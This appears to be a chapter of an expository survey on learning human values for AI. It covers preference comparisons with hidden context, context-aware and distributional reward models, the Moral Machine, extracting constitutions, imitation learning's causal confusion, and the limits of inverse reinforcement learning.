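The formula allows for inconsistent choices, but treats the inconsistency as random variation around a single score. If 60 people out of 100 prefer x to y, the formula scores x about 0.4 points higher, as if everyone had found the choice fairly close. The same split would arise if all 100 had strong preferences, but 60 chose x with one situation in mind and 40 chose y thinking of another.

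### One score for several contexts

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when a developer fits one set of scores to choices that depend on hidden context, the scores rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that adds up how often each option beats each of its rivals. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can assign any score to any option.

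Suppose someone asks a chatbot what to say about a friend's dull novel. Answer A recommends warm praise, B recommends praise and the main criticism, and C recommends a full list of the book's faults. In 60% of comparisons, the judge imagines that the friend writes for fun and ranks the answers A, B, C from best to worst. In the other 40%, the judge imagines that the friend is about to quit her job to write and ranks them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer ranks above each of the others.

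| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: praise | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B: praise and main criticism | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C: list of faults | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

If people prefer A to B in 60% of comparisons, A to C in 60%, and B to C every time, no three scores in the Bradley–Terry formula can fit all the results. Fitting the formula gives scores of about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C, so B ranks first even though A beats each rival more often than not. These scores predict that people will prefer B to A 58% of the time, when they actually prefer A 60% of the time. B scores higher because it always beats C, while A loses to C fairly often.

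Nobody ranks B last, and it is a sensible answer for a chatbot that must say the same thing to everyone. But B wins only because the comparisons include C. If the developer had collected comparisons only between A and B, A would have won by 60% to 40%. C therefore determines whether A or B wins, even though nobody ranks it first and the developer may have included it by chance.

Comparisons also don't record how much each person gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps US students apply to college and can mention Pell Grants, which are for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of its users have high incomes and find this information a slight nuisance and lose 1 unit each, while the other 20% gain 20 units each. Mentioning the grants produces an average gain of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units, but 80% of the comparisons favor leaving them out, so RLHF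 would teach the chatbot not to mention them.

Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who favour A in the novel example falsely ranked B last, B's total would fall to 0.8 and C's would rise to 1.0, so A would win with 1.2.

Hidden context is sometimes harmless. If it adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every option, as when people make small, independent errors about each answer, the scores will usually rank the options by their average value. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover this ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. A developer who wants this ranking has to collect other data, such as ratings of how much each answer would help.

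### Giving each answer a range of scores

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each answer, with a probability for each score. A wide range suggests that the answer's value depends on something missing from the data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on comparisons that Anthropic had collected. In half of them, people chose the more helpful answer, and in the other half, the less harmful one. The reward model had no information about which instruction people had followed. The researchers then gave it pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are requests worded to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. One answer in each pair was safe and the other harmful. They also checked how often the reward model matched people's judgments about which answers to ordinary requests were more helpful.

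| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, both kinds of data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by its average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, judged near its bottom | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging each answer by a score near the bottom of its range roughly halved the rate at which the reward model preferred harmful answers, but lowered agreement on helpfulness by 2 points. The improvement came from using these low scores, since the same reward model did worse than the ordinary one when it used average scores. A second version of the method reduced the rate only to 20.3%. These figures describe the reward models' preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with these models.

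The ranges may be more useful for diagnosis. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that the visible text accounts for:

r² = (variance of average scores between answers) / (that variance + average variance within each answer's range)

In the second version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. A developer could therefore notice that something was missing without knowing what it was. But careless judging would also lower r².

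Caution also works poorly as a replacement for knowing the context. If a nurse asks what dose of a sedative is dangerous, a frank answer is useful to her but could be harmful if someone else asked. A reward model that scores the answer by its near-worst case will give it a low score no matter who asks.

### Telling the reward model the context

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) give the reward model a description of the context along with the request and the answers. They note that people choosing between two answers agree with each other only about 65% of the time, and think missing context is one reason. For instance, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor is asking.

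They also show that the error in the reward model's estimate of how much better one answer is than another has an upper limit:

total error ≤ error in judging the answers in the true context + error from assuming the wrong context

If a reward model evaluates answers well when given the context, nearly all the remaining work is identifying that context. Pitis and colleagues suggest that developers might gain more from paying people to describe contexts than from paying them to rank more answers to ambiguous requests.

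To train such a model, the researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to create more than 20,000 examples in pairs. The two examples in a pair have the same request and the same two answers, but different contexts that reverse which answer is better. In one pair, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An essay about vitamins and the history of the dish is better for a nutrition class, and one about restaurant sales is better for a business competition. A model that ignores the context will be right exactly half the time, so it can't succeed by learning which essay people usually like.

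Pitis and colleagues trained a reward model with 7 billion parameters on these pairs and some general comparisons. When the context was a short scenario like the nutrition class, the model chose the intended answer in 96.2% of new examples, up from 74.9% before training. GPT-4 Turbo scored 74.8%. On a similar test that another team built, the trained model's accuracy rose from 67.9% to 78.7%. The smaller gain suggests that part of its success came from learning the style of GPT-4 Turbo's examples.

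Without such training, reward models could ignore even very clear context. Pitis and colleagues told several models that they were collecting bad examples and that worse answers should get higher ratings. One small model, Llama 3 Instruct 8B, still preferred the normally better answer 86.5% of the time on one set of comparisons, compared with 29.3% for the newly trained model.

These results depend heavily on who supplies the context. GPT-4 Turbo wrote both the contexts and the answers to suit them, deliberately making the right choice easy. People who checked a sample agreed with the intended choice at least 95% of the time. A harder test used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers to their own requests. Nobody had recorded what these voters had in mind, so GPT-4 guessed a context from each request and its two answers. The guesses raised the trained model's agreement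 with the voters only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 had also seen which answer the voter chose, agreement reached 90.9%, but that figure is inflated because the context could give the choice away. Still, the tiny gain from guesses made without seeing the vote suggests that the main difficulty is finding out the context rather than using it.

A person's past choices can supply some of this context. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles, had GPT-4 Turbo choose answers as each user would, and then inferred the profiles from small samples of those choices. A reward model's preferences matched the simulated users' choices 52.8% of the time with no profile, 63.7% with a profile inferred from two choices, 76.2% with one inferred from 32, and 80.3% with the true profile. Real people are probably less consistent than these users. A profile also can't supply facts about a particular occasion,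 such as whether the friend with the dull novel is about to quit her job.

The pineapple essays aren't moral cases, either. They show that a reward model can learn to use a stated context, but they don't show that it would correctly weigh a fact like consent or theft.

### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of moral comparisons comes from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes will kill. Each dilemma describes both groups using the same 22 features: whether the members are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and the number of each of 20 character types, such as girls, male athletes, female doctors and dogs.

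Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18.3 million of these comparisons, from 1.3 million people, to build a system that could make such choices itself. It works as follows:

1. For each voter, an algorithm finds weights for the features that best explain the voter's choices. The method resembles Bradley–Terry but uses a slightly different curve.
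2. The system averages the weights of all the voters.
3. When a new dilemma arises, it gives each option a score by multiplying its features by the average weights, and picks the option with the highest score.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, if people's preferences follow the averaged model, most common voting rules, including Borda count, would pick the same option. The averaged model rules out the kind of disagreement between Borda count and majority voting seen in the novel example by assuming that each option has one score, with random variation around it. It therefore can't represent two groups with opposite reasons for their choices. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that a mixture of several models might be more accurate.

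The system picked the same option as a simulated election among the voters' individual models in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options. This figure measures only how little averaging the models changed the result, not whether the choices were ethical or whether the individual models described their voters correctly. Each voter had made about 14 comparisons, which isn't many for estimating 23 weights (one for each feature, plus one for the size of the group).

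Noothigattu and colleagues also acknowledge that the dilemmas leave out probabilities and degrees of harm, and that including gender and profession is contentious. The system's fixed weights can't represent interactions between features, such as people blaming an adult but not a child for crossing on a red light.

Critics also object to treating the result as ethical. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that people who want to build a moral machine presumably care whether it is moral, not just whether it reflects the values of a region. If the designers leave race out of the dilemmas to keep racial bias out of the cars, they have made an ethical choice of their own. The resulting system then neither reflects the culture accurately nor follows from an ethical principle.

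In *Metaethical Perspectives on "Benchmarking" AI Ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni object to using moral dilemmas to test whether an AI system is ethical. Philosophers design such dilemmas to bring out conflicts between theories and intuitions, so they have no agreed answer to score a system against. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) attributes the popularity of trolley problems as tests for self-driving cars largely to the Moral Machine.

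Noothigattu and colleagues reasonably argue that philosophers have debated ethical principles for centuries without agreeing, while a car whose brakes fail must act immediately. They intend the system only for cases where every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law doesn't settle what to do. Developers could add principles later and use the vote only where the principles gave no answer. This is a good argument for having some fallback, but it doesn't show that millions of quick choices about dilemmas described with little context are a good basis for one.

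They also expect much of the noise from careless or poorly informed voters to cancel out. Averaging removes random errors, but not an assumption that most voters share. If nearly everyone assumes the pedestrians are certain to die, more votes will only make the system more confident about cases in which they are certain to die.

A related project deals better with both problems. Some of the same researchers helped 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, decide which organisations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, who knew the circumstances. Many made up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices about 90% of the time.

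### Extracting principles from comparisons

The Moral Machine's weights are readable because people chose the features in advance. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, tried to extract written principles from comparisons without such a list. The name refers to Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model uses a written list of principles, called a constitution, to judge answers for training. Findeis and colleagues start with the judgments and look for a short constitution that would reproduce them:

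1. A language model looks at each comparison and suggests principles that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups similar principles together.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the comparisons, and the program counts how often the principle picks the answer that people preferred.
5. The program discards principles that don't help or that apply to less than 10% of the comparisons, and keeps the best few.

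To check that the method learns from the data, Findeis and colleagues took 65 comparisons and reversed every choice, so that the worse answer counted as preferred. With a constitution extracted from these, GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed choices in new comparisons, compared with 27% without it. With five times as much data, the figures were 61% and 34%. The method can therefore find a general tendency in a small number of examples, even one that runs against the model's usual choices.

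The principles can also reveal tendencies that nobody intended to teach. On Chatbot Arena, choosing the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched people's choices 57% of the time. In PRISM, a collection of conversations, many on controversial topics, choosing the answer that puts neutrality ahead of information matched 58% of choices where it applied. On Chatbot Arena, it matched only 41%. Perhaps people want neutrality on controversial topics but not on practical questions. If so, "be neutral" is a poor principle without a description of when it applies. But the two collections also had different judges, which might explain the difference.

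Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions may fit the same comparisons equally well, and that a principle matching people's choices may not be their reason for making them. For example, people who choose long answers may be looking for thorough ones.

The method is also badly suited to moral exceptions. It discards principles that apply to less than 10% of comparisons, which keeps trivia out of the constitution but can also exclude exceptions, since they tend to be rare. Suppose people prefer a chatbot that refuses to give out a stranger's address, except in the 1% of cases where a paramedic needs it. The extracted constitution would contain the rule against giving out addresses and omit the exception. A developer could lower the cut-off, but would then have to separate real exceptions from coincidences.

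### Preferences and social roles

All these methods assume that people's preferences are the right thing to learn, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) dispute in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. People construct preferences from their reasons and values, and those preferences change with context. A reward model also has to put every option on a single scale, although people may have no settled way of weighing, say, honesty against loyalty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think learning scores suits only narrow tasks where people are willing to make such trade-offs.

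Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow the norms appropriate to its social role rather than users' preferences, and that everyone with a stake in the matter should agree on those norms. Suppose a student asks for help with an essay and prefers a finished essay to a set of questions about her argument. A ghostwriter should give her the essay, but a tutor should ask the questions. Her preference is the same in both cases, so even a reward model that predicts it perfectly can't determine how the tutor should respond. They would judge the response by the practice it belongs to, much as Rawls judged people's shares by the institutions that produced them.

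This is a convincing objection to asking people only which answer they prefer. It is a weaker objection to comparisons in general, because a developer could ask which answer would be better from a tutor and record that role with the choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize current methods for confusing judgments about a specific norm with all-things-considered preferences, and a more precise question would reduce that confusion.

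Roles also leave many questions about how to act unanswered. Tutors and doctors have had centuries to work out their norms, but the general-purpose AI assistant is a new role, and people disagree about what a good one would do. Even in an established role, the right action depends on context. For example, a tutor might rightly write a paragraph for a student who has broken her wrist and is dictating the words.

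### Adjusting moral theories to the situation

In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) accept that a developer may have to collect people's moral preferences in simplified dilemmas, and propose adjusting for context when the AI system acts. They represent a society's moral views as credences, weights on moral theories that add up to 1. For instance, utilitarianism gets a credence of 0.6 if 60% of people favour it. The system rates each action by its average score across the theories, weighted by credence.

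In their example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save only one of two rooms. The left room contains scarce insulin, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. The country is under blockade, and the robot quickly forecasts that the blockade will last, in which case saving the insulin would save more lives. A better forecast would show that the blockade is about to end. Under utilitarianism, the left room scores 1 and the right room scores 0. Under a rule-based theory that requires the robot to help people in immediate danger, the left room scores 0 and the right room scores 3.

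Szabo and Modgil reduce a theory's credence for an action when the context makes the theory's evaluation of that action unreliable. Utilitarianism's evaluation of the left room depends on the doubtful forecast, so they multiply its credence there by 0.1, from 0.6 to 0.06. The rule-based theory's credence stays at 0.4. Rescaling the two credences to sum to 1 gives about 0.13 and 0.87. The left room's total is 0.13 × 1 + 0.87 × 0 = 0.13. The right room's credences don't change, so its total is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. This is higher, so the robot saves the patient.

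The adjustment doesn't change the decision here. With the original credences, the left room would have scored 0.6, and the robot would still have gone to the right room.

Their second example does change the decision, but in a strange way. It replaces the rule-based theory with two-level utilitarianism, under which the robot follows rules where they exist and otherwise calculates consequences. There is a rule in favour of rescuing the patient, but the robot must calculate the value of saving the insulin, and it is now so slow that all its calculations are unreliable.

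| Theory | Left room: credence | Left room: score | Right room: credence | Right room: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary utilitarianism | 0.60 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.40 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories rank the left room above the right, yet the robot goes to the right. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires that if every theory ranks one action above another, the overall ranking should too. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods can produce such violations, and argue that the violations are a harmless variant of Simpson's paradox. In the best-known case, women had higher admission rates than men in individual departments at the University of California, Berkeley, but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that were hard to get into.

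The comparison is not very reassuring, because the decision depends on where the two-level theory happens to place its zero. Subtracting 3 from both of the theory's scores would leave its preference for the left room just as strong, but the totals would become 1 and 0, and the robot would go left. It makes sense to distrust the theories' agreement, since both rely on the same poor forecast about the insulin, but the formula doesn't capture this. It cuts both credences for the left room by the same factor and then rescales them, which returns them to 0.6 and 0.4.

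Somebody also has to notice that the forecast is unreliable and choose the figure of 0.1. Szabo and Modgil don't claim that people adjust their views by such formulas, or that AI systems should. The proposal is better as an account of what bare dilemmas leave out. For example, suppose people judge that a car in a narrow tunnel should hit the wall, killing its passenger, to avoid killing three pedestrians. In a wider tunnel, the car could scrape along the wall instead, possibly injuring the passenger and seriously injuring one pedestrian. Sacrificing the passenger might then go beyond what morality requires. Noothigattu and colleagues' system couldn't represent this change, because it scores each option by its own features, regardless of the alternatives.

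Szabo and Modgil also suggest that an AI system could learn about context by talking to its user. They imagine an assistant that offers Sally holidays in Malaga and Lanzarote. She picks Malaga because of its smaller carbon footprint. The assistant reminds her that she has previously favoured good-value hotels, which would point to Lanzarote. Sally replies that the weather will be lovely and she will hardly be in the hotel. The assistant might have concluded from her choice alone that she no longer cares about cost.

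## Learning from demonstrations of behaviour

A developer can also record what people do, without asking them to judge anything. An AI system can copy this behaviour, or infer the goal behind it and pursue that goal in its own way.

Suppose a nurse always sits down before giving a patient bad news. A robot that copies her will look for a chair, while one that infers she wants the patient to feel unhurried could also silence its alarms, and would have some idea what to do in a ward with no chairs. But a robot that wrongly infers she sits because her feet hurt will stay standing, since it has no need to rest.

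### Copying and causal confusion

In behavioural cloning, a system learns to copy demonstrated behaviour. It trains on pairs of observations and actions, learning to predict the action from the observation. Developers do a version of this when they fine-tune language models on written demonstrations.

A learner can predict a demonstrator's actions very well for the wrong reasons. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a hypothetical example of two models that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees only the road, while the other also sees the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model that sees the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings almost perfectly. When it drives, however, the light comes on only after the model itself has braked, so it fails to stop for a pedestrian.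 The model that sees only the road drives better, despite having less information.

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. Each task had two versions, only one of which let the learner see the demonstrator's previous action. The Atari games displayed this action as a small number on the screen. The networks had the same design and trained on the same demonstrations. Those that could see the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match those that couldn't, or failed completely. In Pong, the network with the extra information predicted demonstrations it hadn't seen more accurately, but played worse.

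They also cite results by Wang and co-authors, who trained models to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with and without a record of the car's recent path.

| | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen demonstrations | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision figures varied a lot, but the pattern was the same as in Pong. A developer who checked only the models' predictions would have picked the one that drove worse.

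These results don't count against recording more context, because the harmful information was a by-product of the demonstrator's behaviour and not a reason for it. Suppose a hospital nurse adds the note "family informed" to a patient's file after she first phones the relatives. A model that copies her might phone only the families whose files already have the note, so a developer should remove it. The same files may record that a patient asked the nurse not to tell his family. If the developer removed that entry, the model might phone them against his wishes. Both entries help to predict what the nurse does next, so the developer can't use predictive value to decide which to remove.

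Interventions can help identify which features a demonstrator relied on. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network that could work from any subset of its observations, then used two methods to find the right subset. In the first, the network attempted the task with different subsets, and the researchers kept the features that led to high scores. On the two control tasks, this identified the features the demonstrator had used and removed most of the disadvantage of seeing the previous action within tens of attempts. On Pong and one other Atari game, the network did as well as a comparable one that had never seen the previous action. In the second method, the researchers asked the expert what to do in situations where the subsets led to the most different actions. This helped on the control tasks but not on the Atari games.

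The first method is poorly suited to moral learning because it needs a reliable score for each attempt, and a developer who could score conduct reliably would need demonstrations much less. It would also mean letting the model try bad policies on real families. The second method is more practical, since someone can ask the nurse whether she would have phoned if the note had been missing.

Later researchers looked for remedies that needed fewer trial runs or less help from experts. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that the earlier tests added the misleading feature on purpose. It addresses the common case in which a learner repeats the demonstrator's previous action, and its method needs no trial runs. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) presents a method that finds misleading observations by varying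 the starting situation, without asking an expert. *CIVIL* (2025) considers a robot that learns to make coffee while the cup always stands beside a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl.

*GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where the human demonstrator was looking. This is a sensible way to discover that she was watching a cup, but it would be less useful for discovering her moral reasons. If a man turns down a drink because of a promise he made last year, nothing he looks at would reveal the promise.

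### Inferring the goal

In reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward and learns to act in ways that increase it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave an early account of the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

An environment consists of states, the actions available in them, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A policy π picks an action in every state. If R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, a policy that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on earns:

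R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning takes the environment and an observed policy, and looks for a reward function R that makes that policy optimal.

A reward function R that is zero everywhere is consistent with any observed behaviour, because every policy then earns zero and none does better than the observed one. It would fit a nurse's behaviour equally well whether she comforted her patients or ignored them.

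Ng and Russell addressed this by preferring rewards that are zero in most states and under which the observed actions score much higher than the alternatives. This excludes the useless answer, but it relies on an assumption about what goals are usually like, and the behaviour provides no evidence for that assumption.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the ambiguities that matter from those that don't. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states differ from rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1 only in their units and starting point. Both sets lead to exactly the same choices, so nobody needs to decide between them.

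Other ambiguities do matter. In one of their examples, an agent in a grid of squares always takes the shortest route to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value square y a little and so prefer a route through y when that route is no longer than the others. Both goals fit the agent's behaviour in this grid, but they would lead to different behaviour if a wall made x hard to reach.

### Watching the same agent in several environments

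Amin and Singh therefore let the observer move the walls. In a second grid, the agent's route shows that it does value y. In a third, it goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, which gives some idea of how much more it values x.

They also prove that an observer who can design any environment can learn the whole reward, apart from its units and starting point, to any desired accuracy. The method works as follows:

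1. Offer the agent a choice between two states, for many pairs at once. Discard the losers and repeat until one state is left, which is the best. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best state and the worst.
3. Adjust the odds of each gamble until the agent is nearly indifferent. If it would accept a 70% chance of the best state but not a 60% chance, the state's value is between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

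Each round halves the remaining candidates or the remaining uncertainty, so the number of environments needed grows very slowly. With 100 states and an error of at most 0.01, about 20 environments are enough.

Observers can't usually redesign the world like this, so Amin and Singh also tested a more limited observer who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. When the observer saw the agent in a single maze, its estimate for some square was off by more than 5 on average, even with the best of many combinations of maze and settings. The observer could recover the rewards effectively by choosing a series of informative mazes.

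Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that two environments can be enough. They assume an agent that usually takes better actions but sometimes takes worse ones, with a known degree of randomness λ. The observer knows the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each state s. In a single environment, the following reward fits the agent's behaviour whatever function one chooses for v:

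reward(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

The terms with v cancel out, so they don't affect the agent's choices. They lower the reward for entering a state and raise the reward one step later by a larger amount, which offsets discounting. With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The behaviour determines only 300 of them, because the four probabilities in each state have to add up to 1, which leaves 100 free.

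In a different environment, the same actions lead to different states, so the added rewards and penalties no longer cancel. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two environments differ enough, at most one reward function fits the behaviour in both, apart from a constant added to every reward. The behaviour of two agents who share a goal but differ in patience can also be enough to identify the reward function this precisely.

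Suppose a volunteer drives patients to hospital every week. She may care about the patients or just enjoy driving. Both explanations fit as long as driving gets the patients to hospital. If the road flooded and she could phone for a boat to take them, her choice between phoning and going for a drive would reveal much more about her motive than another year of ordinary weeks.

The environments have to differ in the right ways. Cao and colleagues note that if the calculation is poorly conditioned, small errors in estimating the behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with two grids that contain the same kinds of square in different layouts. Unlimited feedback in the first grid still leaves several possible rewards, some of which fail in the second. Teaching in the second grid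 produces a reward that works in both. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the limit on single environments to more general, continuous settings. Behaviour in a single environment also leaves the reward undetermined for situations that never arise there.

### Moral examples from varied circumstances

These results support collecting moral demonstrations from varied circumstances. A single record in which the lender had stolen the book could show better than thousands of ordinary ones whether a borrowed book should be returned to its lender or to its owner.

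The proofs assume that the same reward function applies in every environment, but this is compatible with holism. The reward for returning a book can be high in states where the lender owned it and low in states where he stole it, as long as the description of the state includes the theft.

If the description leaves out the theft, the observer may get a useful warning. Suppose people in one town nearly always return borrowed books to the lender, while people in another town, which has many thieves, often take them to the library. If the records describe both situations identically, there may be no single reward that fits both towns. Cao and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that there is at most one such reward. A developer who found that no reward fitted could start looking for hidden context, though mistakes or different values could also cause the conflict.

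### Values and mistakes

People often fail to do what they think is right, so a learner has to decide which parts of their behaviour to disregard. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that the learner can't work this out from behaviour alone.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person as a pair (p, R). R is her reward, or what she values, and p is her planner, which turns any reward into a policy. The planner includes all her biases, forgetfulness and weakness of will. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Any reward can be part of a pair that fits, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward is.

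Suppose a man promises to ring his mother every Sunday and usually forgets. Most people would say that he wants to keep his promise and has a bad memory. The table shows three degenerate pairs that fit his behaviour just as well.

| Planner | Reward | What this implies about him |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the same behaviour whatever the reward | Zero for everything | He wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he in fact does, 0 for anything else | He wants to do exactly what he does, including forgetting |
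| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he in fact does, 0 for anything else | He dislikes everything he does and always chooses the worst option |

More observation wouldn't help the observer choose between these pairs, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the man would do in every possible situation. This makes the problem harder than the one Amin and Singh solved, where the observer could assume that the agent was pursuing its goal perfectly.

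Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that this preference doesn't help:

1. Take the simplest pair that fits. Running its planner on its reward produces the man's policy, so a program for the pair needs only a little extra code to produce the policy.
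2. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
4. A realistic pair must also specify his biases in detail, such as how often he forgets and what makes him remember, so it is probably more complex.

The fourth step is the weakest. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that human biases are numerous and oddly specific, and that people disagree about what is rational, but they don't prove it.

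Another pair, which puts a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward in the realistic pair, avoids this weakness. The man now wants to neglect his mother, but his planner reverses every goal before acting on it, so he behaves exactly as before. This pair is almost as simple as the realistic one, because it adds only two minus signs. An AI system therefore can't reliably distinguish a person's values from their opposite by preferring simpler pairs. If it chose this pair and set out to help the man, it would try to stop him from ringing.

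One possible reply is that the shortest program that predicts the man's behaviour might contain a part that represents what he wants. A simple theory of his behaviour would then include his values, even if it attached the labels "planner" and "reward" to the wrong parts. This seems plausible, but an observer would still need a way to recognise the part that represents them.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice stays in the game. She could be trying to win money, believing from the odds that her hand is better, or trying to charm Bob by letting him win, believing from his confidence that his is better. In this hand, the two goals are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, someone could check whether it calculated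 the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This would help only if the parts of the program did what their names suggested, and the parts of a human brain aren't labelled.

### Adding assumptions and other evidence

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people choose better options more often and make random mistakes. This assumption works badly when their mistakes are systematic. Suppose a man has promised his daughter to stop drinking, but drinks on 8 nights out of 10. If his choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula used for comparisons between answers, drinking must be worth ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.4 points more to him than staying sober. More nights like these would only strengthen the inference that he wants to drink, because the model cannot represent someone who usually gives in to a temptation that he wishes he could resist.

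Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value and what counts as a mistake. They argue that people must already make such assumptions, because they often agree about what someone else wants. For example, people might assume that a man who is upset after breaking a promise probably wanted to keep it. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", since a developer could try to extract the assumptions that people already share.

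This is a good reply for everyday cases. Language models may have learned many of these assumptions already, because they are trained on so much text in which people explain each other's behaviour. The reply helps less where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. If a manager gives his cousin a job, one observer might see him as loyal, and another might think he has let affection cloud his judgment. Both observers could predict his behaviour perfectly, so a learner that had to decide between them would be taking a moral position.

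Some recent work treats either people's goals or the way goals lead to behaviour as known, and infers the other. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training a model on behaviour whose rewards are already known, so that it learns how goals lead to behaviour and can then infer unknown goals. Developers would need to know some people's real goals, and other people's goals would have to lead to behaviour in a similar way. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) instead recovers the biases of simulated agents across 215 combinations of settings, but only by assuming that their reward is known. Tests on human behaviour are still needed.

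*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates both at once from the choices that language models make in repeated games. A model that cheats its partner may be selfish, or it may be failing to look ahead to the partner's response. The method gives each combination of preferences θ and decision-making flaws ψ a probability:

P(θ, ψ | choices) ∝ P(θ) × P(ψ) × P(choices | θ, ψ)

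This reflects uncertainty better than assuming a particular flaw and reporting a single answer, because the uncertainty about flaws carries over to the preferences. But Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies. If two combinations of preferences and flaws make the observed choices equally likely, the last term is the same for both, and their relative odds depend entirely on the starting assumptions P(θ) and P(ψ).

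People's mistakes also change as they learn. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who tries to infer someone's goals while watching her improve at a task. They assume either that her average shortfall from the best she could have done shrinks towards zero, or that she settles into a pattern of mostly good choices. Under these assumptions, they prove that some inference methods come with guarantees and that in other cases no guarantee is possible. A trainee nurse's later shifts might therefore be better evidence of what she values than her first week. But this depends on her improving, and people can repeat the same moral mistake all their lives.

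### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

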